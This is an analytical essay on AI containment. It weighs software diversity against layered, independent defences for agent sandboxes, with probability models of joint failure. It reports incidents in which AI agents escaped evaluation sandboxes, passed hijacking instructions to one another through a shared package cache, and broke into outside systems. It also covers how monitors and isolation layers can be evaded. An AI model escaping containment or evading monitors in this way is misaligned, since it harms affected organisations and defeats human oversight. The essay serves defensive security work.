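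The benefit of diversity also depends on how quickly operators can repair their systems. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, about a flaw in widely used encryption software, Geer wrote that "Only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure". But one remedy he suggested was to recover so quickly that users might not notice the failure. Sandbox operators who could repair their systems before an attack spread would gain much less from diversity than operators facing a zero-day that an attacker uses everywhere at once.

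A narrower policy would call for diversity only where a shared failure would do the most harm. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) argues that many organisations can reasonably accept a monoculture because it is cheaper and easier to run, but that government agencies, especially those responsible for national security, should buy communications software from more than one supplier. He discloses that his consulting firm has had clients with an interest in such purchases. Under an equivalent policy for AI, the largest laboratories and cloud providers would not all rely on the same isolation software, while smaller developers could use whatever suited them. The laboratories would then have to tell one another which isolation software they run.

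## The case for one well-defended stack

Bruce Schneier signed the 2003 report on the Windows monoculture, but by 2010 he thought its argument had serious flaws. He explained them in a magazine exchange with Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer who had attacked the report when it appeared. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier still called monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but he thought it mattered more to defend the systems people already had. He quoted Mark Twain: "Put all your eggs in one basket, and then guard that basket!" Schneier was writing about office computers and servers, and some of his objections apply better than others to AI sandboxes.

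### Identical software in varied settings

Schneier thought comparing a software monoculture to a potato field exaggerated how alike computers are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and patches. He cited the Storm worm, which infected between 1 million and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible targets.

Others had already questioned whether software monocultures exist. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), Aucsmith doubted that the many versions and configurations of Windows or Linux count as "essentially the same software". Ranum called the concept "ridiculous" in a mailing-list post, *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS* (2005). In his half of the 2010 exchange, he added that owners install fixes at different rates and that many systems are only loosely connected. Securosis, in *Ranum's Right, for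 the Wrong Reasons*, found those points shaky but agreed with his conclusion. It argued that attackers had broken into systems every week for 15 years, and the internet kept running because companies are much better at recovering from attacks than at preventing them.

In his 2004 debate with Charney, Geer replied that Ranum had too much faith in the variety of Windows software, according to the attendee's notes. The Storm figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Infecting ten million computers is serious, and Storm spread mostly through emails that people had to open, so its limited reach doesn't show how far an attack could spread without user action.

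Schneier's objection is weakest within one operator's fleet, because operators usually start sandboxes from a few standard images on hosts with the same settings. A flaw that lets code out of one sandbox will probably work on the rest. Settings differ more between companies. A flaw in gVisor could let code out of sandboxes at both Anthropic and Tencent, but the attacker would then face two different networks, with different credentials and monitoring. These differences would limit what the attacker gained after the escapes more than they would prevent them.

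Identical copies can even help the defenders. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that separate copies of one program watch for attacks together and warn one another when they detect one. Similarly, an operator that spotted an attack on gVisor could send every other gVisor user a warning that applied directly to them. This works only if somebody notices the attack before it reaches most copies.

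### The cost of running two systems

A company that runs both Windows and Linux needs more expertise and money than a company that runs only one, though less than twice as much, because some of the knowledge overlaps. Schneier worried mainly that this cost would weaken security. He thought one operating system locked down by experts was far safer than two configured by less expert staff.

In his reply to Geer in *Monoculture*, Aucsmith listed other drawbacks of running several systems. A company that has written its own applications would need a version for each system, and its computing would become more complex. He pointed out that airlines don't buy different types of aircraft as protection against a design defect that grounds one of them. Krazit reported that Charney made the same comparison in 2004. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work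 on any plane, and it accepted that one order from the regulator could ground the whole fleet. Charney added that companies with a single supplier find it easier to install fixes.

A second system also brings its own flaws. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes industry analyst Michael Gartenberg, who noted that 16 of the 29 advisories a leading security response team issued in one year involved Linux or other open-source products. He thought a second system made sense only when it did something useful that the first couldn't.

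An AI developer that ran both gVisor and Firecracker would take on similar extra work. It would need engineers who understood both, and they would have to maintain two sets of host settings and keep up with two streams of security fixes. They would also have to do compatibility work like Tencent's repairs to gVisor.

Advocates of diversity accept that it costs money. CERIAS's *Diversity*, a 2007 post from Purdue University's security centre, argues that organisations can plan and budget for the drawbacks of diversity but can't address those of monoculture as easily. Geer told the 2004 audience that the risks of monoculture cost more than diversity does, but neither he nor the post gave figures.

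Most of these burdens fall on an organisation that runs both systems itself. If Anthropic used gVisor and another laboratory used Hyper-V, each would still need only one set of specialists. But outside contributors would be divided between the systems. Every gVisor user benefits from the fixes that Tencent contributed. If the same users were spread over five userspace kernels, each kernel would probably get fewer testers and fewer fixes.

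### Two varieties and more places to attack

Schneier thought a company with two operating systems, or routers from three suppliers, was little better off than a company with one. Potatoes in South America are resilient because farmers there grow hundreds of varieties, and Charney thought computing would need millions, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004). He cited Slammer, which infected far less than 1% of the machines on the internet but produced enough traffic to slow the whole network. A Google employee in the audience said that the company ran several platforms, but an attack from Windows machines elsewhere could still swamp its Unix servers.

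These examples show that machines with different software can suffer from an attack they are immune to. Using two varieties still has some value, since an even split halves the number of sandboxes that one flaw can open. Attackers who collect a flaw for each product are a harder problem. Cowan (2003), in *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, estimated that defeating two different systems takes an attacker about twice the effort of defeating one, and that deploying two costs the defender about twice as much. On that estimate, diversity gives the defender no particular advantage. But the estimate assumes that a second flaw is about as easy to find as the first, which may not be true of a well-tested hypervisor.

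Schneier also argued that diversity can make a network less secure. A network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so every additional product gives attackers another possible way in. If a laboratory runs copies of a dangerous model in both gVisor and Firecracker sandboxes on one internal network, an escape from either could reach whatever the laboratory is protecting. The objection is much weaker when separate organisations use different products, because an escape at one company doesn't by itself open another company's sandboxes.

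Charney also thought monoculture had little to do with the success of spies who want to steal data quietly or alter it, because they pick their target and study it. A laboratory that has to contain one especially capable model may even gain if its competitors run the same software and report the flaws they find.

### Attacks on configuration, code and trust

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of attack. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argue that the usual warning about monocultures is too simple, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. They had run a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*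 (2008), sorts attacks by where the weakness comes from. The last column of the table applies the report's categories to AI sandboxes.

| Kind of attack | Who introduces the weakness | Effect of diversity | Example in AI containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator or user who sets up the system | Harmful, because experts can't check every setup | Sandboxes that can contact one another because nobody changed Kubernetes' default |
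| Technology | The software's developers | Helpful, because the copies don't all share one flaw | A flaw in gVisor or KVM |
| Trust | The designer of the system or network | Harmful, because any of several products can give the attacker a way in | An escaped agent that uses a host's credentials to reach other machines |

Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture because they believed configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness, and experts could prepare one standard setup and lock it down. They wanted the Air Force to reduce the damage from technology attacks by moving quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which randomised its memory layout. They also advised giving each program and machine only the access it needed, as a defence against trust attacks.

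Their case for monoculture depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind, and the workshop had no data on that. They also admitted that randomisation often turns a takeover into a crash. The Air Force couldn't tolerate many crashes in the systems it uses to command forces. An AI developer can usually tolerate losing a sandbox, so randomisation may suit sandboxes better than it suited the Air Force. A host kernel crash would be worse, because it would stop everything else on the machine.

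The report is more cautious about hypervisors, because running many servers on one hypervisor adds another monoculture. An attacker who defeats the hypervisor can control every server on it. The report also warns that current attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A capable attacker has no reason to use a subtle flaw while a simple configuration mistake still works, so an organisation that fixes its configuration should expect more attacks on the software itself, where a monoculture is most exposed.

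### Components that others have tested

Anthropic makes the most direct argument for shared software in AI containment. Its engineers write that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". gVisor and seccomp had withstood well-funded attackers since long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic focused its reviews on the newer parts it had added around them. The company reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. Outside researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code's startup code that could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

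This evidence is useful because it covers three products with different isolation designs, but it comes from one company, which doesn't say how often anyone seriously attacked each component. Birman and Schneider's warning also applies. An attacker who can get data out through a faulty proxy doesn't need to attack gVisor, so gVisor's good record may be partly due to attackers having easier ways out.

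Advocates of diversification can accept Anthropic's advice to avoid homemade components, because developers can still choose among several mature ones. Anthropic itself uses several, and different laboratories could choose different ones. But few mature components exist, and any new rival to gVisor would start without a track record.

A long record may also be worth less against AI attackers than against human ones. It shows that the people who attacked a component rarely found a way through, or at least rarely revealed one. AI models may be able to search more code at lower cost and find flaws those people missed. Anthropic says more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, though it doesn't say what kind of sandbox.

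A new component isn't necessarily safer, since nobody has tested it thoroughly against AI or human attackers. For any one sandbox, the older component is probably still the better choice. But if an AI system finds a serious flaw in the older component, far more sandboxes will be exposed because its good reputation led more people to use it.

### A small kernel with a proof

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left. The strongest technical case for concentration therefore rests on making the trusted part of the system small enough for engineers to prove it correct. If a kernel had no flaws in the protections it enforces, running it everywhere would add no risk at that layer.

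The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it does only the most basic jobs, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) described the original proof, which covered about 8,700 lines of C code, about 1% as much as Anjali and colleagues examined in the Linux kernel.

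The seL4 team first wrote an exact mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to each system call. They then proved that the C code matches this description for every input, and a computer program checked the proof. This property, called functional correctness, rules out whole classes of common programming errors. The team later proved that seL4 can enforce integrity, so that programs can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, so that they can't read it without permission. They also extended the proof from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs. seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts the proofs at 1.3 million lines and reports no violation of a proved property since 2009.

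These proofs depend on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. The binary proof removed the need to trust the compiler, but the hardware must still behave as the team modelled it. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an ordinary driver can't break the kernel's security, but a driver for a device with direct memory access can, because such a device reads and writes memory on its own. Those drivers need proofs too. The confidentiality proof also assumes that no information leaks through side channels the model leaves out, such as timing.

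seL4's proofs apply only to certain configurations of the kernel. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people use "verified" for anything from a check that a program never divides by zero to a full proof of correctness. The seL4 FAQ advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

None of the AI developers or sandbox vendors discussed above documents running agents on seL4. A likely reason is that agents need a complete Linux environment, with package installers, compilers and test tools, which a microkernel doesn't provide. An operator could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, using seL4 in place of KVM. Speed is probably not the obstacle, since the project says seL4 is 2 to 10 times faster than comparable systems.

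Devices would still be a problem. Network cards, fast disks and GPUs use direct memory access, and a modern GPU driver contains far more code than seL4. Processors have hardware that can limit which memory a device reaches, but an operator who used it to contain an unverified driver would rely on that hardware and its settings as well as on the proof. Kubernetes and most of the tools around it are built for Linux hosts. A company that moved to seL4 would have to write a lot of new software to replace or adapt them, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this new software would be the weakest part.

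Advocates of diversity can also reply that copies of a proved kernel share its assumptions. If every laboratory ran seL4 on processors that departed from the proof's hardware model in the same way, the discovery of that flaw could let an attacker defeat the isolation in all of them. The proof also would not cover an egress proxy that sends data to the wrong place, or an orchestrator that starts an agent outside its sandbox.

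## The case for independent layers of defence

A laboratory that has to contain a dangerous model is much better protected if a flaw in its hypervisor isn't enough to let the model out. It gains little when a competitor picks a different hypervisor. People who favour independent layers therefore care more about whether a component's failure alone would cause a breach than about who else runs that component.

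Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage grows as models become more capable and get more access. If that continues, even very rare failures of a barrier will become harder to accept.

### What independence requires

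Defence in depth means putting several barriers in an attacker's way, so that whoever gets past one still faces another. An extra barrier helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the others, so the number of barriers is a poor measure of protection. Two firewalls of the same make share every flaw in the product. Even firewalls of different makes do little against someone who holds a password that can reconfigure both.

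Separate code is the most obvious requirement. gVisor and the Linux kernel behind it come close to meeting it.

Credentials need the same separation, because an attacker who breaks one layer can get through another that accepts the same key. Many of the separate sandboxes in OpenAI's research environment held the same key to a package service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another on that service. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends keys that each cover a single task and expire when it ends.

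The barriers also need different administrators. If one engineer can switch off both the sandbox and the firewall, a single mistake, stolen account or successful deception can remove both. A shared supporting service creates the same problem. For example, an orchestrator that starts the sandbox and sets its network rules can undo both.

Detection should run outside the machine it watches, because an attacker who controls a machine can usually switch off the monitoring on it. CoSAI wants logs kept out of the agent's reach, in a form that reveals tampering even to a reader who doesn't trust the log store. It also wants barriers to raise an alarm when they block something. Claude broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations without the organisations noticing, and Anthropic found out only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs.

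An attacker who gets past one barrier can often stay there and work on the next, so OpenAI is too optimistic when it argues that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them "simultaneously". CoSAI describes a test in which some models found a gap in one part of a hardened sandbox, then got around its network restrictions through the connection to the model itself, which the operator had to leave open. Layers stop a patient attacker only if somebody notices and repairs the first break before the attacker gets through the rest.

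### OpenAI's new architecture

In August 2026, OpenAI published its lessons from the July incident, in which agents left an evaluation through the package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for prevention, detection and mitigation. It also said operators should never assume that any one control is fully robust, because groups of agents search for gaps at machine speed and may find the one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect setup.

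The old environment already had more than one barrier. OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately from the container itself, and the agents had no direct internet connection. But the agents could reach shared services that had wider access than they did. The new architecture assumes that an unknown flaw may compromise any workload, service or machine.

High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in a virtual-machine sandbox, and two separate layers limit its network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. High-risk code has no route to the internet, even through another service, apart from a cache of internet content that some work requires. Further controls should prevent the code, or a compromised service, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can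 still reach, and it has removed the package service that the agents exploited. Even an attacker who took over a whole cluster should have few or no routes out.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, sensors on host machines, and automated probes that regularly test the barriers. Other monitors read the reasoning that agents write as they work. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying that attack, so the estimate is a poor guide to how early the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

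Monitoring an agent's reasoning and changing how a model behaves both add useful layers because a kernel flaw doesn't directly affect them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures reduced this by up to 96%. The measures discussed in the paper include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses.

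This kind of layer mostly helps against a model that oversteps its limits while trying to finish a task. CoSAI calls such safeguards soft controls, because they vary between models and further training can remove them entirely. It says the sandbox has to hold "against a model that wants to escape".

### Physical and hardware separation

Bruce Schneier recommended relying on one well-guarded system in 2010, but he doubts that an ordinary virtual machine can be that system for AI. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes "It won't work" and quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. The tester found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to remove any doubt, and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack.

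A stronger version of the case for layers is therefore that no software barrier should be trusted by itself. The most detailed proposal is *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which describes a hypervisor for models that could threaten humanity's existence. Guillotine would contain the model itself, whereas most sandboxes discussed so far contain the commands that an agent runs, while the model runs elsewhere.

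An ordinary processor runs the hypervisor and its guests on the same cores, where they share caches and other internal structures that can leak information. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory. No physical connection runs from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so a software mistake can't create one. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect and change its state, or cut its power. They can also stop the model from creating or rewriting executable code, which Mickens and colleagues see as a way to prevent self-improvement.

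When the model needs a disk, a network or a GPU, it writes a request into a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request, deals with the device itself and puts the result back. This lets the hypervisor see every exchange, but it rules out the direct hardware access that cloud providers use for speed. GPUs do most of the computation when a model runs, so the delay could be substantial. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would raise operating costs but give no measurements, because they present a design without a prototype.

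The hypervisor could be fairly simple because it doesn't have to share cores between guests or emulate hardware for them. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that it is correct and cite seL4 as a precedent. Formal verification is the best technical argument for concentration, but they don't rely on it alone.

Physical controls back up the software with six levels of isolation. At the lowest level, the model works normally through monitored channels. At the next three levels, operators can restrict those channels, close them all while keeping the model powered for inspection, or shut everything down and physically disconnect the cables. At the fifth level, the system damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and at the sixth it destroys the installation, for example by fire or flooding.

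Seven administrators control how strictly the model is confined. Loosening the confinement takes five votes and tightening it takes three, so a model that had persuaded four administrators still couldn't loosen it, and the other three could tighten it. The hypervisor can request only stricter confinement. It also exchanges regular signals with the administrators' console, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

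In normal operation, a model in Guillotine can use a network through the hypervisor, although the Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, summarises the system as "air-gapped", meaning it has no network connection. Even a real air gap can fail. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers sometimes breach supposedly air-gapped systems through ingenuity or with somebody's help. To guard against such help, Mickens and colleagues would have inspectors check whether a model had persuaded technicians to alter its hardware or add more.

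The table compares OpenAI's plan with Guillotine on the five requirements for independence.

| What should be separate | OpenAI's plan | Guillotine |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtual-machine sandbox and two layers of network controls | Hypervisor on its own cores, backed by physical switches |
| Credentials | Shared package-service key removed from new workloads | Permission for one device at a time |
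| Administrators | Not specified | Five of seven to loosen, three to tighten |
| Supporting services | Isolated, restricted or replaced | Reached only through the hypervisor |
| Detection | On hosts, on networks and in agents' written reasoning | On separate cores, but inside the hypervisor |

One weakness of Guillotine is that its misbehaviour detector is part of the software hypervisor. A flaw that gave the model control of the hypervisor could also let it disable the detector, and the console might keep receiving normal signals. The administrators could still cut the power, but they would need some other reason to suspect a problem.

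### Whether sandboxing is enough

All of these barriers are meant to keep an AI system away from things it shouldn't reach, but an agent can also do harm through channels it is allowed to use. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses this problem. Matthew Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he mostly referees other people's arguments about AI safety.

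Willison (2026) quotes Green on agents at OpenAI that ran in separately isolated sandboxes but left one another instructions in a shared package cache. Those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green sees in this "the two halves of a worm", a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Personal agents that read email, Slack or WhatsApp could provide both. Green also cites OpenAI's evidence that models will spread such self-replicating instructions, though he says nobody has yet seen a worm like this in the wild.

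A worm like this can spread without any kernel or hypervisor failing, so varying the isolation software wouldn't stop it. If the agents all run on one model, a message that hijacks one will probably hijack many others. An operator can close the package cache as a channel by making it read-only. Email is harder to close, because an assistant that can't read or send messages is of little use. Guillotine takes the drastic step of having its hypervisors identify themselves to every machine they contact and refuse connections from one another.

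In a simpler example from CoSAI, a consumer agent booking a gym class found that the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. The agent never left its sandbox, and it used access its owner had deliberately given it. The missing barrier was in the booking system, which should have limited whose reservations the agent could change.

Sandboxing alone isn't enough, but it is still worth doing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They don't consider the problem solved, because those methods will have to improve as agents do. Still, they expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment.

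### What extra layers cost

Every new layer adds code that can have flaws. The Trail of Bits tester whom Schneier quotes warns that even giving a virtual machine a display adds something to exploit. OpenAI's package service was partly a protective layer, because it let sandboxes install software without contacting public sites, but it became the agents' main way out.

This objection is strongest against layers that have privileges of their own. Defeating a filter that can only block traffic leaves an attacker roughly where they would have been without it, but defeating a service with internet access or valuable keys gives the attacker those as well. A privileged layer may still be worth having, but it needs barriers around it too. A package service, for example, is probably worth having if the alternative is to let every sandbox contact public sites directly.

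People may also neglect one layer because they trust another. OpenAI ran the July evaluation with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on the sandbox to contain the models. In later preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent cut attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. The measurement may have required switching off the safeguards that block cyberattacks, but doing so made containment depend more on the sandbox.

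Sometimes a supposed layer of defence doesn't exist. Willison recounts that in Anthropic's evaluation incidents, the company had told Claude it had no internet access, when in fact it did because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. CoSAI recommends testing before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should, which would catch a mistake like this.

Layers can also obstruct one another. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A safety check called auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions before they run, let a malicious program start. In a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

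Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. A security tool on the host can see every system call from an ordinary container but few from gVisor or a microVM, where a second kernel handles most of them. An operator can put a sensor inside the sandbox, but the agent may be able to tamper with it. The operator can instead have the second kernel report the calls it handles, but then isolation and detection depend on the same code.

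Guillotine avoids part of this problem by letting separate cores read the model's memory. But that conflicts with another protection that Mickens and colleagues mention, running models in confidential computing environments to prevent theft of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those environments work by hiding memory from the host, and therefore from any monitor that runs there.

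## What diversity and layering do to the odds

The three positions disagree partly about arithmetic, and an invented example shows where they differ. In it, ten organisations run AI agents in sandboxes. Each isolation stack in use has a 5% chance a year of a breach, independently of the other stacks, and a breach opens the sandboxes of every organisation on that stack. Nobody has measured the real figure, so the 5% is illustrative, like every other probability in the sandbox examples that follow.

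### Ten operators

If all ten operators share one stack, there is a 5% chance that containment fails for all of them and a 95% chance that it fails for none. If they split evenly between two stacks, the chance that both stacks hold is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The same multiplication works if each of the ten operators has its own stack.

| Arrangement | At least one operator falls | Five or more fall | All ten fall | Expected number that fall |
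|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stack | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Two stacks, five operators on each | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| Ten stacks | 40% | 0.006% | Almost zero | 0.5 |

The expected number of breaches is the same in every arrangement, because each operator faces a 5% chance. If all ten operators share one stack, breaches are rare but affect all ten at once, while ten separate stacks lead to more frequent breaches that usually affect one operator.

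Diversity across operators therefore lowers the risk of disaster if every operator would have to fail at once, but raises it if one escape is enough. A little diversity can also be worse than none. If losing half the operators would be a disaster, moving from one stack to two nearly doubles the chance of one.

*Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) quotes Halvar Flake on a company that keeps copies of a valuable file on a few randomly chosen computers. If every computer runs the same operating system, a thief needs a way into that system. If the computers run different systems, a way into any system that holds a copy is enough, so Flake, who wrote exploits, urged companies, "Please diversify!" The post argues that this is true only of secrets. If the company mainly wants the file to survive, diversity helps, because a worm that wipes every machine with one operating system will leave copies on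 the others.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, found the same reversal in the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers look up addresses. Extra servers make the service harder to shut down, because an attacker has to disable all 13, but they also give the attacker more targets if quietly corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole set.

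When one failure is enough to cause a collapse, the risk depends heavily on the number of machines. In 2005, Geer calculated how small each computer's risk must be in a company where one infected machine can bring down the rest. If each of *y* computers has a chance *x* of infection, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. With 5,000 computers, a risk of 1 in 7,200 per machine makes an infection as likely as not. With 100,000, a risk of 1 in 144,000 per machine gives the same odds.

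The formula treats infections as independent, but identical machines tend to catch the same infection together, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (2005). Correcting for this doesn't strengthen the case against monoculture. For a given risk per machine, clustered infections leave more periods with none, which lowers the chance of at least one. Another reader thought that a company with 1,000 machines would find it easier to put one operating system behind firewalls in ten separate networks than to support ten operating systems. Separate networks would slow an infection that spreads from machine to machine, but not an attacker who can reach all ten with the same flaw.

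### Two layers in one system

When one operator puts two barriers around an agent, the attacker has to defeat both. If each barrier has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that designers can rarely justify the assumption of independence. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with spare pumps and generators, which one design error or one bad maintenance procedure can disable together. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for this. It takes each component's total chance of failure, Q, and assigns a share β of it to causes that disable both components. The rest, (1 − β)Q, strikes each component separately. The chance that both fail is then approximately:

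P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared cause. The second is the chance that both components happen to fail for separate reasons. With Q at 5%, the results are:

| Share of failures common to both layers (β) | Shared cause | Separate causes | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.20% | About 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.06% | About 2.6% |
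| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% |

At β = 0.1, nine failures in ten are still independent, but the shared tenth accounts for most of the cases where both layers fail. It makes losing both nearly three times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. Adding a second layer cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of 1/β, which here is ten.

Shared failures matter more as the layers get better. If each layer failed only 0.1% of the time and the two were independent, both would fail once in a million. With β still at 0.1, both would fail about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often. An operator with two strong layers should therefore worry more about what the layers have in common than about the remaining flaws in either one.

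Adding barriers doesn't solve this if the shared cause defeats the new ones too. With Q at 5% and β at 0.1, a third layer lowers the chance of total failure from 0.70% to 0.51%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 0.5%. Halving β to 0.05 while keeping two layers lowers it to 0.48%. Removing one shared credential or supporting service could therefore reduce the risk more than adding another barrier.

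Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods of making AI models behave safely. They compare one method that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and 10% if they always fail together. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. At β = 0.1, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than the single method.

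Nuclear regulators estimate the shared part from plant records, mostly with more detailed models related to the beta-factor model. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1.1% of failure events disable two pumps together, for one type of failure in motor-driven pumps. This isn't quite β, because it counts events rather than failed pumps. The share is about 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, and it varies widely between types of equipment. Recorded common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for safety but leaves less data for updating the estimates. The researchers are still studying how to produce such estimates for digital control systems. AI containment has no comparable record,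 and how often separately written software fails together has to be measured by experiment.

An operator could still measure how much two layers' failures overlap. For AI models that write and check code, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. A similar ratio could work for a sandbox and the network controls outside it. In the example with β = 0.1, the network controls fail 5% of the time overall but 14% of the time once the sandbox has failed, so the ratio is 2.8.

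Layers and diversity also combine. Suppose each of the ten operators adds a second layer with β = 0.1, and different stacks still fail independently:

| Arrangement | At least one operator falls | All ten fall | Expected number that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-layer stack | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Two two-layer stacks | 1.4% | 0.005% | 0.07 |
| Ten two-layer stacks | 6.8% | Almost zero | 0.07 |

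Adding layers lowers both the chance of at least one escape and the expected number of breaches, whether operators share a software stack or use different ones. Using different stacks only makes simultaneous breaches at many operators less likely while making a breach somewhere more likely. An operator who doesn't know which outcome is worse can therefore add layers without deciding.

### Changing the assumptions

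Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because it describes the operator's uncertainty about when the next successful attack will come. They accept that past data are nearly useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. Even so, one design can be better than another across a wide range of inputs to the calculation, and varying those inputs shows whether it is.

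The stacks may not be equally secure. Suppose the ten operators split evenly between a stack with a 5% chance of a breach and one with a 10% chance. Compared with all ten using the better stack, the chance of at least one breach rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the expected number of operators breached rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the chance that all ten are breached falls from 5% to 0.5%. Adding a weaker stack can still make total failure much less likely, though the operators who use it face a higher risk themselves.

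Splitting the users could also leave each stack with fewer testers and fixes, as advocates of concentration warn. Suppose a split between two stacks doubles each one's yearly chance of a breach to 10%. The chance of at least one breach becomes 19%, and the expected number of operators breached doubles to one. The chance that all ten are breached together is 1%, still well below the 5% for a single stack. Two stacks would be worse than one on that measure only if each had a yearly chance of a breach above 22%. Loss of scrutiny is therefore a strong objection if the main concern is a single escape, but a fairly weak one if it is that everyone will fail together.

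The chance of a breach also changes from year to year. Suppose that in five years out of six each stack has a 1% chance, and in the sixth a new method of finding flaws raises it to 25% for all of them. The average is still 5%. But two stacks with no code in common both fail in about 1% of years, four times as often as in the simple example, because their bad years coincide. Separate code prevents joint failures caused by shared code, but not those caused by changes that affect all software at once.

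The 40% figure for ten stacks assumes that each stack keeps its full 5% chance of being breached however many stacks there are, so ten stacks must attract ten times as much effective effort as one. If a single group of attackers could instead study only one stack a year, with a 5% chance of success, the chance of any breach would stay at 5% with ten stacks, and a breach would affect only one operator. Diversity would then not increase the risk, even if one escape is enough to cause the full harm. If attackers can study every stack with little effort, the 40% is closer to the truth.

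Operators also differ in the models they hold. In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) model every computer as equally valuable to an attacker and every flaw as equally hard to find. They say these assumptions suit mass attacks on consumer machines better than targeted attacks on companies or armed forces. The ten-operator example also treats operators as equals. If only one of the ten has a model capable of catastrophic harm, that operator's own 5% matters most.

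Layered defences are also weaker against attackers who choose their methods. Littlewood and Strigini write the chance that two defences both fail as the product of their separate chances of failing plus a covariance, which is positive when the same attacks tend to defeat both. They add that designers can aim for a negative covariance, which the beta-factor model can't represent, by making each layer strong where the other is weak.

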